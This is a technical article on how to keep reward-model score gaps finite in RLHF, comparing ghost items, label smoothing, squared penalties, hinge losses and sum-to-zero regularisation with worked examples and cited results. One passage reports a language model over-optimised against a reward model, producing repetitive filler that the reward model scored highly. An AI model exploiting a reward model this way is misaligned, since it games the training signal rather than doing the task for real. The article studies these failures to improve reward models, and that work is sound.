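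The other option is cross-validation, which means fitting the model with several weights and keeping the one that best predicts held-out results. Glickman did this for the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season. The best weight was 40, equivalent to adding 80 invented games to each team's 162 real ones. It reduced the rating gap between the top and bottom teams from 1.37 to 0.89. Plain maximum likelihood already gave finite ratings for this season, so the large weight's only benefit was better predictions. Baseball teams are close in strength, and a reward model may need much less shrinkage. Glickman also advises matching the held-out data to the prediction task. A reward model has to score responses to new prompts, so developers should hold out whole prompts rather than single comparisons.

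### Evidence from related methods

The direct evidence on ghost items comes from models with free scores. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, simulated assessments in which judges compared 100 pieces of work, each 20 times. With random pairings, a ghost item with a weight of 0.25 substantially reduced both the bias and the average error of the scores. The ghost item was not effective when each round paired items with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament. Of the four methods, only adding a small fraction of a win for every item over every other worked well under that schedule. The schedule matters for some reward data because *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* uses Swiss-style rounds for groups of five or more attempts.

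Glickman tested the phantom player only on baseball results and lists Plackett-Luce rankings as a possible extension. Several neural methods use parts of the idea, but none combines a fixed anchor with a win and a loss for every response.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural reward model with a Plackett-Luce loss and a virtual item with a score of 0. The items it ranks are comparisons, ordered by how strong each preference seems, based for example on how quickly the annotator answered. A comparison's score is the gap between its winner's and loser's scores. The virtual item always comes last, which teaches the model that the gaps should be positive. But no comparison ever ranks below it, so doubling all the gaps in a correctly ordered ranking still improves the fit.

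The nearest precedent outside reward modelling is in web search and advertising. In *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models*, Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022) changed the training loss of neural ranking models to fix the scale of their scores, and report that this can also resolve unstable training. According to *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025), one of their losses uses virtual candidates to stop the ranking loss from diverging. A virtual candidate has its own label, so it wins a share of every choice. Fixing its score stops the other scores from rising without limit. However, a result with a label of zero never wins, so its score can still fall without limit. In the tests in *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (2024), this loss ranked slightly better than two other losses by Yan and colleagues but had the worst calibration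 of the three. An anchor can therefore stabilise training without making the predicted probabilities accurate.

The evidence on calibration is better for a prior on each pair. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* trains a language model that reads some example preferences before it scores a new pair. The training loss penalizes moving away from a uniform prior over preference probabilities. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the best-fitting probability for the preferred response is 11/12, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.4. The proof treats the outputs for each pair as free parameters, so it does not show that a network with shared parameters reaches this value.

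In an experiment, the researchers reversed some of the example preferences and measured how closely the model's choices matched the proportion reversed. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.25 without the penalty, 0.14 with a fixed penalty, and 0.10 with a penalty that shrank as the number of examples grew. A prior on preference probabilities can therefore improve calibration in a neural reward model, but this prior applies to the gap between the two responses in a pair, not to each response's distance from a fixed anchor.

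Other work penalises large values directly. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) adds a squared penalty on the rewards in preference-based reinforcement learning "to prevent unbounded reward values". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models with seven or eight billion parameters on judgements that also record how much better one response is. Each model learns thresholds that divide the difference between two responses' scores into levels, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The paper proves that if all training pairs fall on the correct side of every threshold, multiplying the scores and thresholds by any number above 1 improves the fit. In its experiments, the thresholds grew without limit when training didn't include a squared penalty on them.

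The conclusion that this penalty guarantees a finite best fit does not hold when the scores are free. A pair at the highest level has a threshold below its score gap but none above it, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, even when the thresholds stay fixed. Pseudo-comparisons would prevent this because they penalise the response scores directly.

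## Where shared parameters break the guarantee

Pseudo-comparisons limit the scores of the responses in the training data. However, developers mostly use a reward model to score new responses that a language model writes during reinforcement learning. These responses have no pseudo-comparisons, and the reward model scores them using parameters fitted only to the training responses.

### New responses have no anchor

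Take a linear reward model with two features and a single training pair. Response A has features (1, 0.01), B has features (1, 0), and the annotator prefers A. Their scores are

$$r_A = \theta_1 + 0.01\,\theta_2, \qquad r_B = \theta_1.$$

The two weights can produce any two scores, so with the default $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the best fit gives the same scores as free parameters would, 0.76 and −0.76. To produce them, $\theta_1$ must be −0.76 and $\theta_2$ must be 1.51/0.01, or about 151. A new response with features (1, 1) therefore scores about 150. Both training scores are within 1 of zero, as guaranteed, yet the model gives the new response a probability of almost 1 of beating A.

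The new response's features equal 100 times A's minus 99 times B's, so its score is 100 × 0.76 + 99 × 0.76. If its features had been a weighted average of A's and B's, with no negative weights, its score would have been between theirs. The less the training responses differ in the second feature, the further the model has to extrapolate:

| Difference between A and B in the second feature | Weight $\theta_2$ | Score of the new response |
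|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 151 | 150 |
| 0.001 | 1,513 | 1,512 |

The training scores and the training loss are the same in every row. Pseudo-comparisons act only on scores, so they don't penalise a large weight that produces moderate training scores.

Even the sign of the new score is unreliable. If the true value of $\theta_2$ is 1, A's true lead over B is 0.01, so annotators prefer A 50.25 percent of the time. The new response then scores about 150 or about −150 with nearly equal probability. With 10,000 such pairs, the standard error of $\theta_2$ would still be about 1.3, more than its true value.

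Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bound the error of the maximum likelihood estimate for linear reward models, assuming that $\theta$ has limited length. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, the error shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, but they measure it in a norm that weights each direction by how much the training pairs differ along it. In the example above, an error of 150 in $\theta_2$ counts as only 1.5, and an error in $\theta_1$ does not count at all. They also construct problems in which always choosing the response with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, however many comparisons there are. To avoid this, they discount responses that the data cover poorly.

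Neural reward models also give high scores to strange texts. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) prints an answer that a language model wrote after extreme optimisation against a reward model. Asked for a company that gives back to the community, the language model repeated phrases about ensuring compliance, trust and integrity over and over. The reward model gave this text 7.1, while a "gold" model that stood in for human judgement gave it −0.9. The two scales may differ, but the answer is clearly bad. Small changes to a text can also distort scores. *reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on transformed inputs and proposes training them to give similar scores to a text and its paraphrase. This made a model more robust to paraphrases and to other transformations that it had not seen in training.

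Pseudo-comparisons need no annotator, so developers could also add them for unranked responses. In the two-feature example, adding half a win and half a loss for the new response lowers its score from 150 to about 0.02, but A's lead over B also falls, from 1.51 to about 0.0003. The model has only one weight for the second feature, so it cannot separate A from B clearly and keep the new response near zero. The method would also protect only against texts similar to those developers had sampled, and the language model's responses change as it trains.

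### Finite scores without finite parameters

In the two-feature example, the weights were large but finite. The annotator's judgement alone would not determine $\theta_1$, because A and B have the same first feature, but the pseudo-comparisons do. In general, a linear model with pseudo-comparisons has exactly one best $\theta$ if the features of the training responses span the whole feature space.

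Pseudo-comparisons cannot determine the weight of a feature that no training response has. Suppose a feature records whether a response contains a table, and none of the training responses does. A weight of zero and a weight of a million then fit the data equally well. Gradient descent changes $\theta$ only by combinations of the training responses' feature vectors, so this weight keeps its random initial value, which affects the score of any later response that contains a table.

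In a network with several layers, the parameters can be unbounded even when no feature is missing. Suppose a lower layer multiplies a feature $x$ by $a$ and the head multiplies the result by $b$, so the score is $abx$. If A has $x = 1$ and B has $x = -1$, the best fit requires only that $ab = 0.76$. Both $a = 1$, $b = 0.76$ and $a = 0.001$, $b = 760$ satisfy this.

These settings can give very different scores to new responses. Suppose the lower layer also passes on a second feature $z$, which is zero in all training responses, so that the score is $b(ax + z)$. A new response with $x = 0$ and $z = 1$ scores 0.76 under the first setting and 760 under the second. Gradient descent with very small steps would not reach the second setting from moderate starting values of $a$ and $b$, because it keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant. This limit comes from the training algorithm rather than the loss, which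 is the same for both settings.

Some networks have no finite best parameters, even though their scores stay finite. Suppose the score is $b\tanh(vx)$, a response with $x = 1$ beats one with $x = -1$, and a response with $x = 2$ beats one with $x = -2$. With the pseudo-comparisons, the loss is lowest when both winners score 0.76. But for any finite positive $v$, the winner with $x = 2$ scores higher than the winner with $x = 1$, so the network approaches the lowest possible loss only as $v$ goes to infinity.

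As $v$ grows, new responses in this last model still score between roughly −0.76 and 0.76, although a tiny change in $x$ near zero can flip the sign of the score. In the two-feature example, all the weights were finite, yet a new response scored 150. Finite parameters are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for moderate scores on new responses.

### The prior does not fade

For a fixed set of items, pseudo-comparisons have less influence as real comparisons accumulate. Another NASCAR season would add dozens of races but few new drivers, so the shrinkage that Turner and colleagues describe would weaken. In preference data, each new ranking usually includes new responses, and each new response adds its own pseudo-comparisons, so the ratio of pseudo-comparisons to real ones stays the same as the dataset grows.

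Suppose each pair contains one response with a certain feature and one without it, and a share $p$ of annotators prefer the response with the feature. The model has one weight for the feature and a constant. With a very large number of pairs, each judged once, the best-fitting gap $d$ satisfies

$$\sigma(d) + \varepsilon\tanh(d/4) = p.$$

The number of pairs does not appear in this equation. Without pseudo-comparisons the second term vanishes, and $d$ equals the true gap.

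| Share who prefer the feature | True gap | Fitted gap, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Fitted gap, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.15 | 1.97 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.47 | 3.11 |
| 100% | infinite | 1.51 | 3.34 |

With the default weight, the fitted gap in the first row is still only 0.63 after a million pairs, so the model predicts 65 percent agreement where the true figure is 73. Very small gaps shrink by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$, and larger ones shrink by more. The true gap at 99 percent is 4.6 times the true gap at 73 percent, but the ratio between the fitted gaps is only 2.3. Multiplying all the scores by a constant after training would not restore the true ratio.

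In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs with a single error feature, a very large gap is reasonable, but the default pseudo-comparisons keep it at 1.51, the same as after one judgement.

Developers could instead make $\varepsilon$ smaller as the dataset grows. If the pseudo-comparisons for all 10,000 pairs together weigh as much as those for a single pair at the default, the gap rises to 9.9. But a flexible network that memorises each pair would then also reach gaps of 9.9. The number of pseudo-comparisons depends on the number of responses, not on how many judgements support each parameter, so $\varepsilon$ still determines the scale of the scores, whatever the size of the dataset.

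### Pulling one score towards zero moves others

When parameters are shared, the pseudo-comparisons of one response also change the scores of others. In a linear model, the ghost term for response $i$ has the gradient $\varepsilon\tanh(r_i/2)\,\varphi_i$. One step of gradient descent on that term, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the score of another response $j$ by

$$-\eta\,\varepsilon\tanh(r_i/2)\;\varphi_i\cdot\varphi_j.$$

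If the two responses have similar features, $\varphi_i\cdot\varphi_j$ is positive. Pulling a high score down towards zero then lowers the other score too, even if it is already below zero. The same formula holds for small steps in a neural network, with the gradients of the two scores in place of the features.

With a common ghost item, this can make the model reverse annotators' preferences. Suppose a linear model has a constant and two features, the number of correct steps in a response and whether its tone is friendly. Half the prompts are long problems and half are short ones, and annotators judge two kinds of pairs:

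- In three quarters of the pairs, the two responses have equally many correct steps (ten on a long problem, none on a short one), and the friendly response wins.
- In the other quarter, an unfriendly response with one more correct step (ten against nine, or one against none) beats a friendly response.

A weight of 2 on correct steps and 1 on friendliness ranks every pair correctly. But with a common ghost item and the default pseudo-comparison weight, the best fit is 0.016 for each correct step and 0.69 for friendliness. Under this fit, the response with more correct steps has only a 34 percent chance of winning in the second kind of pair, although annotators preferred it every time.

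This happens because any useful weight on correct steps would push scores for long problems far above zero and scores for short ones far below, and the pseudo-comparisons penalise both. Each pair contains a friendly response or two that differ in tone, so a weight on friendliness spreads the scores much less. If each prompt has its own ghost item with an adjustable score, the best fit gives the winner a lead of 1.51 in every pair. A network flexible enough to recognise each prompt could produce the same lead with one ghost item shared by all prompts.

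### Inside neural reward models

These examples are small enough to solve exactly. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured how score gaps grow in neural reward models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their heads have no constant, so a response's score is the product of three factors:

$$r = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\psi,$$

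where $\psi$ is the angle between the head's weights $w$ and the hidden state $h$. If A beats B, the gap has the same form:

$$d = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h_A - h_B\rVert\cos\psi_\Delta,$$

where $\psi_\Delta$ is the angle between $w$ and the difference of the hidden states. The gap can therefore grow because the head's weights become larger, because the hidden states move apart, or because their difference lines up better with the head.

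Hong and colleagues found that the length of $w$ stayed near 1 from the start of training to the end, in four models with four random seeds each. The distance between the winner's and loser's hidden states grew steadily over the one epoch they tracked, and much more for some pairs than for others. They explain the stable length of $w$ by the gradient for the head, whose length is the prediction error times this distance. Early in training the distance is small, and later the prediction error is small, so the head never receives a large update.

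The short training run may be enough to explain this. With 51,200 pairs in batches of 128, an epoch has 400 steps. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the learning rate peaked at $3 \times 10^{-6}$ and then fell to zero, so under Adam no weight could move by more than about 0.0006. If the hidden state has 2,048 numbers, a typical head weight starts at about 0.022, so the head's length could change by only about 3 percent. A longer run or a higher learning rate might well change it more.

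In either case, a penalty on the head's weights alone would not have prevented this growth, because it happened in the lower layers. The product formula does limit the scores on new responses, since $\cos\psi$ cannot exceed 1, but the limit can be large. In the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, hidden states had lengths of about 180, so a head of length 1 could produce scores anywhere between about −180 and 180.

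### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

Hong and colleagues argue that reward models generalise poorly mainly because the lengths of their hidden states vary too much. They propose batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss to keep the sum of the scores in each batch close to zero.

They tested it on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 language models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the preferences in place of human annotators. The reward models trained on two responses to each training prompt and then faced four tests:

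- the other two responses to the same prompts
- new prompts, with responses from the same pool of models
- the training prompts, with responses from four other models
- new prompts, with responses from those four other models

The first test measures accuracy. The others use Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In each cell, the result with the standard loss comes first and the result with the penalty second:

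| Reward model | Same prompts and models (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 81.3% → 81.3% | 0.616 → 0.620 | 0.512 → 0.525 | 0.507 → 0.521 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 84.2% → 84.2% | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.560 → 0.562 | 0.557 → 0.557 |
| Llama 3B | 84.8% → 84.9% | 0.679 → 0.702 | 0.620 → 0.640 | 0.609 → 0.631 |
| Qwen 3B | 85.0% → 85.4% | 0.705 → 0.720 | 0.592 → 0.599 | 0.587 → 0.611 |

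Before rounding, the penalty improved 15 of the 16 results. The gains are small, since a rise of 0.02 in τ puts only one more pair in a hundred in the right order. They are negligible for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and largest for the two 3-billion-parameter models. Unfamiliar response styles hurt much more than unfamiliar prompts. With the standard loss, the larger Qwen model's τ fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the responses to new prompts also came from new models.

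The team also trained language models against these reward models with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The language models' ArmoRM scores kept rising with the penalised reward model but stagnated in the second half of training with the standard one.

A final experiment used reward models with 8 billion parameters and the 80,000 preference pairs of the Skywork dataset. On RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles, the penalty raised accuracy on the hard pairs, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. Accuracy fell on the easy pairs, where the correct answer has that style. The penalised model seems to rely less on style, but its overall accuracy barely changed.

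The results on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses with those of a reference model, fit this reading. A small language model trained against the penalised reward model wrote responses about 40 percent shorter, and its win rate rose from 8.41 to 9.02 percent. Hong and colleagues call this a 7 percent increase, which is correct in relative terms but is only 0.6 percentage points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 9 percent has a standard error of about one percentage point. The shorter responses are therefore a much clearer result than the higher win rate.

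### Does the penalty limit large scores?

The published penalty is the square of the average score in a batch. If a batch has $n$ pairs, and pair $i$ has an average score $m_i$ and a gap $d_i$, its two scores are $m_i + d_i/2$ and $m_i - d_i/2$. The penalty is then

$$\left(\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(m_i + \tfrac{d_i}{2}\right) + \left(m_i - \tfrac{d_i}{2}\right)\right]\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\right)^2.$$

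The gaps cancel exactly, as they do in the *BaseReward* penalty on single pairs. A batch in which every winner scores 1,000 and every loser −1,000 has no penalty, so with free scores and perfectly consistent preferences, the gaps still grow without limit.

With shared parameters, the penalty can limit the gaps indirectly, because larger head weights also increase the differences between the pairs' averages. This effect is weak at the penalty weight of 0.001, which Hong and colleagues used in the four tests. Suppose every pair has the same gap, and the pairs' averages vary around zero with a standard deviation equal to that gap. In batches of 128 pairs, the gap then keeps growing until it reaches about 8.9, where the model gives the loser a 1 in 7,000 chance of winning.

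The paper says that the penalty acts most strongly on the most extreme scores, and supports this with a gradient that does not match the formula. The derivative of the published penalty with respect to a response's hidden state is

$$\frac{\bar r}{n}\,w,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score in the batch. It is the same for every response in the batch, however extreme its own score. In the May 2025 preprint, equation 28 has the response's own score in place of $\bar r$. That would be the gradient of a different penalty, the average of the squared scores, which does limit the gaps. With free scores and a weight of 0.001, it would stop the gap in a unanimous pair at about 5.8. The abstract of the final conference version, by Hong and colleagues, still describes the method as constraining abnormally large rewards. That description fits a penalty on squared scores, but not the penalty in the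 preprint's formula.

The measurements also barely support the claim about the lengths of hidden states. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the plotted lengths run from 174 to 186 for Qwen and from 90.75 to 92.75 for Llama. A difference of a few percent in length changes a score by only a few percent, so large differences between scores must come mainly from the angle $\psi$. Hidden states can also move apart without becoming longer. For example, two hidden states of length 180 with an angle of 10 degrees between them are a distance of about 31 apart.

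The alternative losses that Hong and colleagues tested help separate the possible explanations. A hinge loss limits runaway gaps by no longer rewarding a larger gap once it reaches a set size. It beat the standard loss in only 5 of the 16 results, though it should have worked well if runaway gaps were the main problem. Another loss also compares each response with a fixed score of zero, which the annotator's preferred response always beats and the other always loses to. This resembles a ghost item without the opposing results that keep scores finite, so it pushes the gaps wider. It did worse than the standard loss in all 16 results. Stronger pressure towards large gaps therefore seems harmful, but simply limiting the gaps does not reliably help.

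The benefits of the sum-to-zero penalty may still be real. They appear in several models and are clearest on new prompts and responses. A better offset cannot explain them, because Kendall's τ depends only on the order of responses to the same prompt, and RLOO subtracts the rewards of other responses to that prompt, so the offset affects neither. The penalty must have changed what the lower layers learned, but the experiments do not show how.

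Other work also finds that changes in the hidden states affect generalisation. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) observe in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* that training with a randomly initialised head can distort the features a language model has already learned. They kept the original text-generation layer alongside the reward head and trained both together, so that the hidden states stayed useful for writing text. With 40,000 training pairs, accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose from 68.8 to 71.5 percent. On HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it rose from 70.3 to 78.7 percent. Freezing the lower layers gave only 63.9 and 68.6 percent, so the hidden states need to change during training.

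The sum-to-zero penalty did not raise average accuracy when another group tested it. Xie and colleagues, whose own method rescales updates by the distance between hidden states, added the penalty to a Gemma reward model with 2 billion parameters. The model's average accuracy on RewardBench was 72.23 percent with the penalty and 72.25 percent with the standard loss. Accuracy rose by about one point on safety and fell by about one point on reasoning. Hong and colleagues used different benchmarks, so this does not refute their results, but it suggests that the gains depend on the model, the data or the benchmark.

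## Other ways to keep the scores finite

Pseudo-comparisons are one of several ways to keep score gaps finite. Others change the judgements, the scores, the loss function or the model's parameters. A simple example for comparing these methods is a pair of responses with free scores, in which A beats B once. The default ghost item gives this pair a gap of 1.51.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats a fixed share $\alpha$ of each judgement as if the annotator had chosen the other response. If A beats B, A gets $1-\alpha$ of a win and B gets $\alpha$ of one. Since $\log\sigma(-d) = \log\sigma(d) - d$, the loss becomes

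$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d) - \alpha\log\sigma(-d) = -\log\sigma(d) + \alpha d.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a charge proportional to the gap, as Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, also derive. The slope of the first term shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, but the slope of the charge stays at $\alpha$. The loss is lowest where $\sigma(-d) = \alpha$, so

$$d = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

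At $\alpha = 0.1$ the gap is 2.20, and A has a 90 percent chance of winning.

Repeating the judgement multiplies both terms by the same number, so a thousand unanimous judgements also give a gap of 2.20. With the ghost item, the gap is 7.64. Smoothing also shrinks the gaps of contested pairs, however much data there is. If A wins two comparisons out of three, the gap falls from 0.69 to 0.55, and it falls by the same amount if A wins 200 out of 300.

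Smoothing gives every loser a small win, so each comparison adds links in both directions to the win-loss network. Any connected network is then strongly connected, and its score gaps are finite. But smoothing adds no link between responses that nobody has compared, so each prompt's score offset remains undetermined.

With shared parameters, label smoothing limits the average score gap between paired training responses. Each pair adds at least $\alpha|d|$ to the loss, so if the total loss is no higher than at zero scores, the average size of the gaps is at most $(\log 2)/\alpha$, or 6.9 at $\alpha = 0.1$. This limit does not apply to new responses. In the earlier example, where A and B differ by only 0.01 in their second feature, a gap of 2.20 requires a weight of 220 on that feature. A new response with a value of 1 for that feature then scores 220 higher than B.

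Rousseeuw and Christmann (2003) proposed a similar remedy for logistic regression in *Robustness against separation and outliers in logistic regression*. They assume that the recorded outcome is strongly related to an unobservable true outcome but not equal to it. They replace each recorded 0 or 1 with a value slightly above 0 or below 1, and their estimate always exists, even on separated data. Their program, *MEL* (Rousseeuw and Christmann, 2001), sets these values so that the average outcome normally stays the same. With its default setting and equally many zeros and ones, a 1 becomes 0.995 and a 0 becomes 0.005. With the same amount of smoothing, the score gap for a pair judged once would be 5.30.

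Wang and colleagues tested label smoothing on a generative reward model, which reads two responses and predicts the label of the better one. Here the gap is the difference between the two labels' logits, the numbers that the network converts into probabilities. In a model with 3 billion parameters, smoothing at 0.1 raised accuracy from 68.4 to 70.6 percent on held-out pairs and from 82.1 to 83.6 percent on RewardBench. With 8 billion parameters, accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source was highest at 0.01 (71.9 percent), while accuracy on RewardBench was highest at 0.1 (85.1 percent). Larger amounts of smoothing lowered accuracy on both tests.

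This model's reward is an average of two probabilities, so it always lies between 0 and 1, and these gains cannot come from preventing infinite rewards. Smoothing may instead have made the model less likely to memorise individual verdicts.

### Assuming that some answers are random

An early RLHF paper allowed for annotators' mistakes in a different way. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, assumed that annotators answer at random 10 percent of the time. The predicted probability that A wins is then

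$$0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05.$$

Half of the random answers are right by luck, so under this model annotators reverse 5 percent of clear preferences. Label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.05$ rests on a similar assumption and gives a gap of 2.94. Under the random-answer model, however, the likelihood of A's win keeps rising towards 0.95 as the gap grows, so unanimous judgements still have no finite best fit.

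Label smoothing adds errors to the data, so the Bradley-Terry model has to fit a mixed record of wins and losses. The random-answer model instead allows for errors in its predictions. If the data contain fewer errors than this model predicts, an even larger gap between the scores fits them better.

The random-answer model can make gaps infinite even when annotators disagree. If A wins 96 comparisons out of 100, the Bradley-Terry gap is 3.18, but the random-answer model's best-fitting gap is infinite because it cannot predict a win rate above 95 percent. If A wins two comparisons out of three, the gap is 0.78 under the random-answer model and 0.69 under Bradley-Terry.

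The random-answer model does limit the loss from a contradicted prediction. If the reward model puts B ahead by 20 and the annotator prefers A, the ordinary loss is 20, but the random-answer loss cannot exceed $-\log 0.05$, or about 3.0. A single mistaken label therefore has much less influence on the fit, but the reward model also learns little from its own large mistakes. When it wrongly puts B ahead by 10, the gradient correcting the order is less than a thousandth of its size under the ordinary loss.

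### Squared penalties on the scores

A common way to guarantee finite scores is to add a penalty on their squares,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2.$$

This penalty corresponds to a normal prior on each score, with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. Procaccia and colleagues call the resulting estimate a standard method for RLHF and note that the penalised loss is strictly convex, so it has a unique minimum. They say the penalty is necessary when there may be more than one annotator, but even a single annotator's perfectly consistent judgements have no finite best fit without the penalty.

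For one pair judged once, the two scores are again equal in size and opposite in sign, and the gap satisfies

$$\sigma(-d) = \lambda d/2.$$

At $\lambda = 0.1$ the gap is 2.13. Each response's number of wins minus its expected number under the model equals $\lambda$ times its score. A has one win and an expected 0.89, and the difference of 0.11 is $\lambda$ times its score of 1.06. Repeated judgements widen the gap, because the penalty does not grow with their number. A thousand unanimous judgements give a gap of 7.84.

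The penalty fixes the offset of the scores as well as their scale, because it grows when both scores move away from zero together. Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation penalises only the average score in a batch, so the gaps between scores can still grow without limit.

The squared penalty differs from the ghost item mainly in how hard it pulls on large scores. It pulls a score $r$ towards zero with force $\lambda r$, which grows without limit, while the ghost item's pull, $\varepsilon\tanh(r/2)$, never exceeds $\varepsilon$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the squared penalty pulls harder only on scores above about 4.9.

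This matters when parameters are shared. In the earlier example with length as the only feature, a squared penalty lowers the score of the very long response when there are many ordinary pairs:

| Ordinary pairs | Score of the long response, ghost item | Score of the long response, squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 34 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 47 |

A squared penalty also improves the worst case, because no training score can exceed $\sqrt{2L_0/\lambda}$ at the best fit, where $L_0$ is the data loss when all scores are zero. This limit grows with the square root of the dataset's size, while the ghost item's grows in proportion to it. For 10,000 rankings of four responses, the limit is about 800 with the squared penalty and 63,600 with the ghost item.

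However, the single long response shrinks the gaps in ordinary pairs more under the squared penalty than with the ghost item. Under the squared penalty, it reduces the gap in each of the 1,000 ordinary pairs from 2.13 to 0.94. With the ghost item, it reduces the gap only from 1.51 to 1.42. An occasional extreme score therefore has less effect on the other responses when the pull on it is bounded than when the pull grows with the score.

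Chaudhury and colleagues tested several strengths of the squared penalty on the free scores from their loop-free comparisons. They set $\lambda = 1/C$ and varied $C$ from 0.1 to 10. For a single comparison, these values would give the following gaps:

| $C$ | $\lambda$ | Gap | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.10 | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.13 | 89% |

The team used the fitted rankings to predict which of 993 arithmetic problems five language models would answer unreliably. Performance fell when $C$ was below 1, where the penalty makes all the solutions look almost equally good. It was stable from 1 upwards, so the team chose 1. This stability suggests that the predictions do not depend on the exact scale of the scores. The method converts scores into win probabilities, which change little once the gaps between scores are large. The team interprets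 the stability as confirmation that the scores remain bounded, but the experiment did not measure their size, and the penalty already guarantees that they are bounded at every $C$.

### Margins and hinge losses

Several reward-model losses include a number called a margin, but not every margin limits the gap between scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a margin that multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair by 1, 3 or 10, depending on how much the two responses differ in quality. A factor of 10 has the same effect as ten unanimous judgements. The gap still grows without limit, and late in gradient descent it is about 2.3 larger than it would be with a factor of 1.

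*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a margin $M$ from the score gap $d$ inside the logistic function, so the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(d - M)$. Its reward model scores how well language models play fictional characters. The margin is large when the reward model's text-generation layer assigns the preferred response a much higher probability than the other. The full method, which also adds unlabelled data, ranked preferences 13 percent better than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. But a fixed positive margin only shifts the loss curve to the right, so the loss still falls as $d$ grows, and late in training $d$ is larger by about $M$ than it would be without the margin.

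A hinge loss does stop rewarding larger gaps. With a margin of 1 it is

$$\max(0,\; 1 - d),$$

which is zero for every gap of 1 or more. A finite best fit therefore exists for a unanimous pair, but it is not unique, since a gap of 1 and a gap of 1,000 are equally good. Gradient descent with small steps stops when the gap reaches 1. Identity preference optimisation, a way to train the language model directly on preferences, instead penalises gaps on both sides of a target.

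The hinge loss also ignores the strength of a preference. It is lowest at a gap of exactly 1 whether A wins 51 comparisons out of 100 or 99. This may be one reason the hinge loss rarely helped in the reward models that Hong and colleagues trained.

With shared parameters, any $\theta$ that gives every winner a lead of at least 1 is a best fit, and so is any larger multiple of it. The margin also doesn't limit the scores of new responses. In the two-feature example, a training gap of 1 already requires a weight of 100.

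### A Beta prior on each preference

The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* takes example preferences as input before it scores a new pair. It gives each response a utility $u$, which serves as the score, and a confidence $s$. The difference in utilities gives the expected win probability, $\mu = \sigma(u_w - u_l)$. The two confidences determine $\tau$, which measures the model's certainty about that probability. Together, $\mu$ and $\tau$ describe a Beta distribution over the preferred response's true chance of winning.

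The paper's loss has two parts. The first favors distributions that make the observed win likely. The second penalizes distributions that differ from a Beta($a$, $b$) prior. This penalty is a weight $\lambda$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

To find the minimum, the paper combines the two parts into a single divergence. The loss equals a constant plus $\lambda$ times the divergence from Beta($a + 1/\lambda$, $b$), so it is lowest when the model produces exactly that distribution. The observed judgement therefore counts as $1/\lambda$ wins on top of the prior, and the best win probability is

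$$\mu^* = \frac{a + 1/\lambda}{a + b + 1/\lambda}.$$

The paper uses a uniform prior, with $a = b = 1$. A penalty weight of 1 then gives a win probability of 2/3 and a score gap of 0.69, while a weight of 0.1 gives 11/12 and 2.40.

A repeated judgement does not change these values, because each copy brings its own penalty. With a uniform prior, the best probability is in fact the same as under label smoothing with

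$$\alpha = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda},$$

which is 1/3 for a weight of 1 and 1/12 for a weight of 0.1. What the Beta objective adds is the estimate of confidence and a penalty that depends on the number of examples.

In the paper's main version, the penalty weight is $\lambda/N$, where $N$ is the number of example preferences. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best gap rises from 2.40 with one example to 5.08 with sixteen, the largest number used in training. The examples concern other prompts, so letting the gap grow with $N$ assumes that they reveal a standard that also applies to the new pair.

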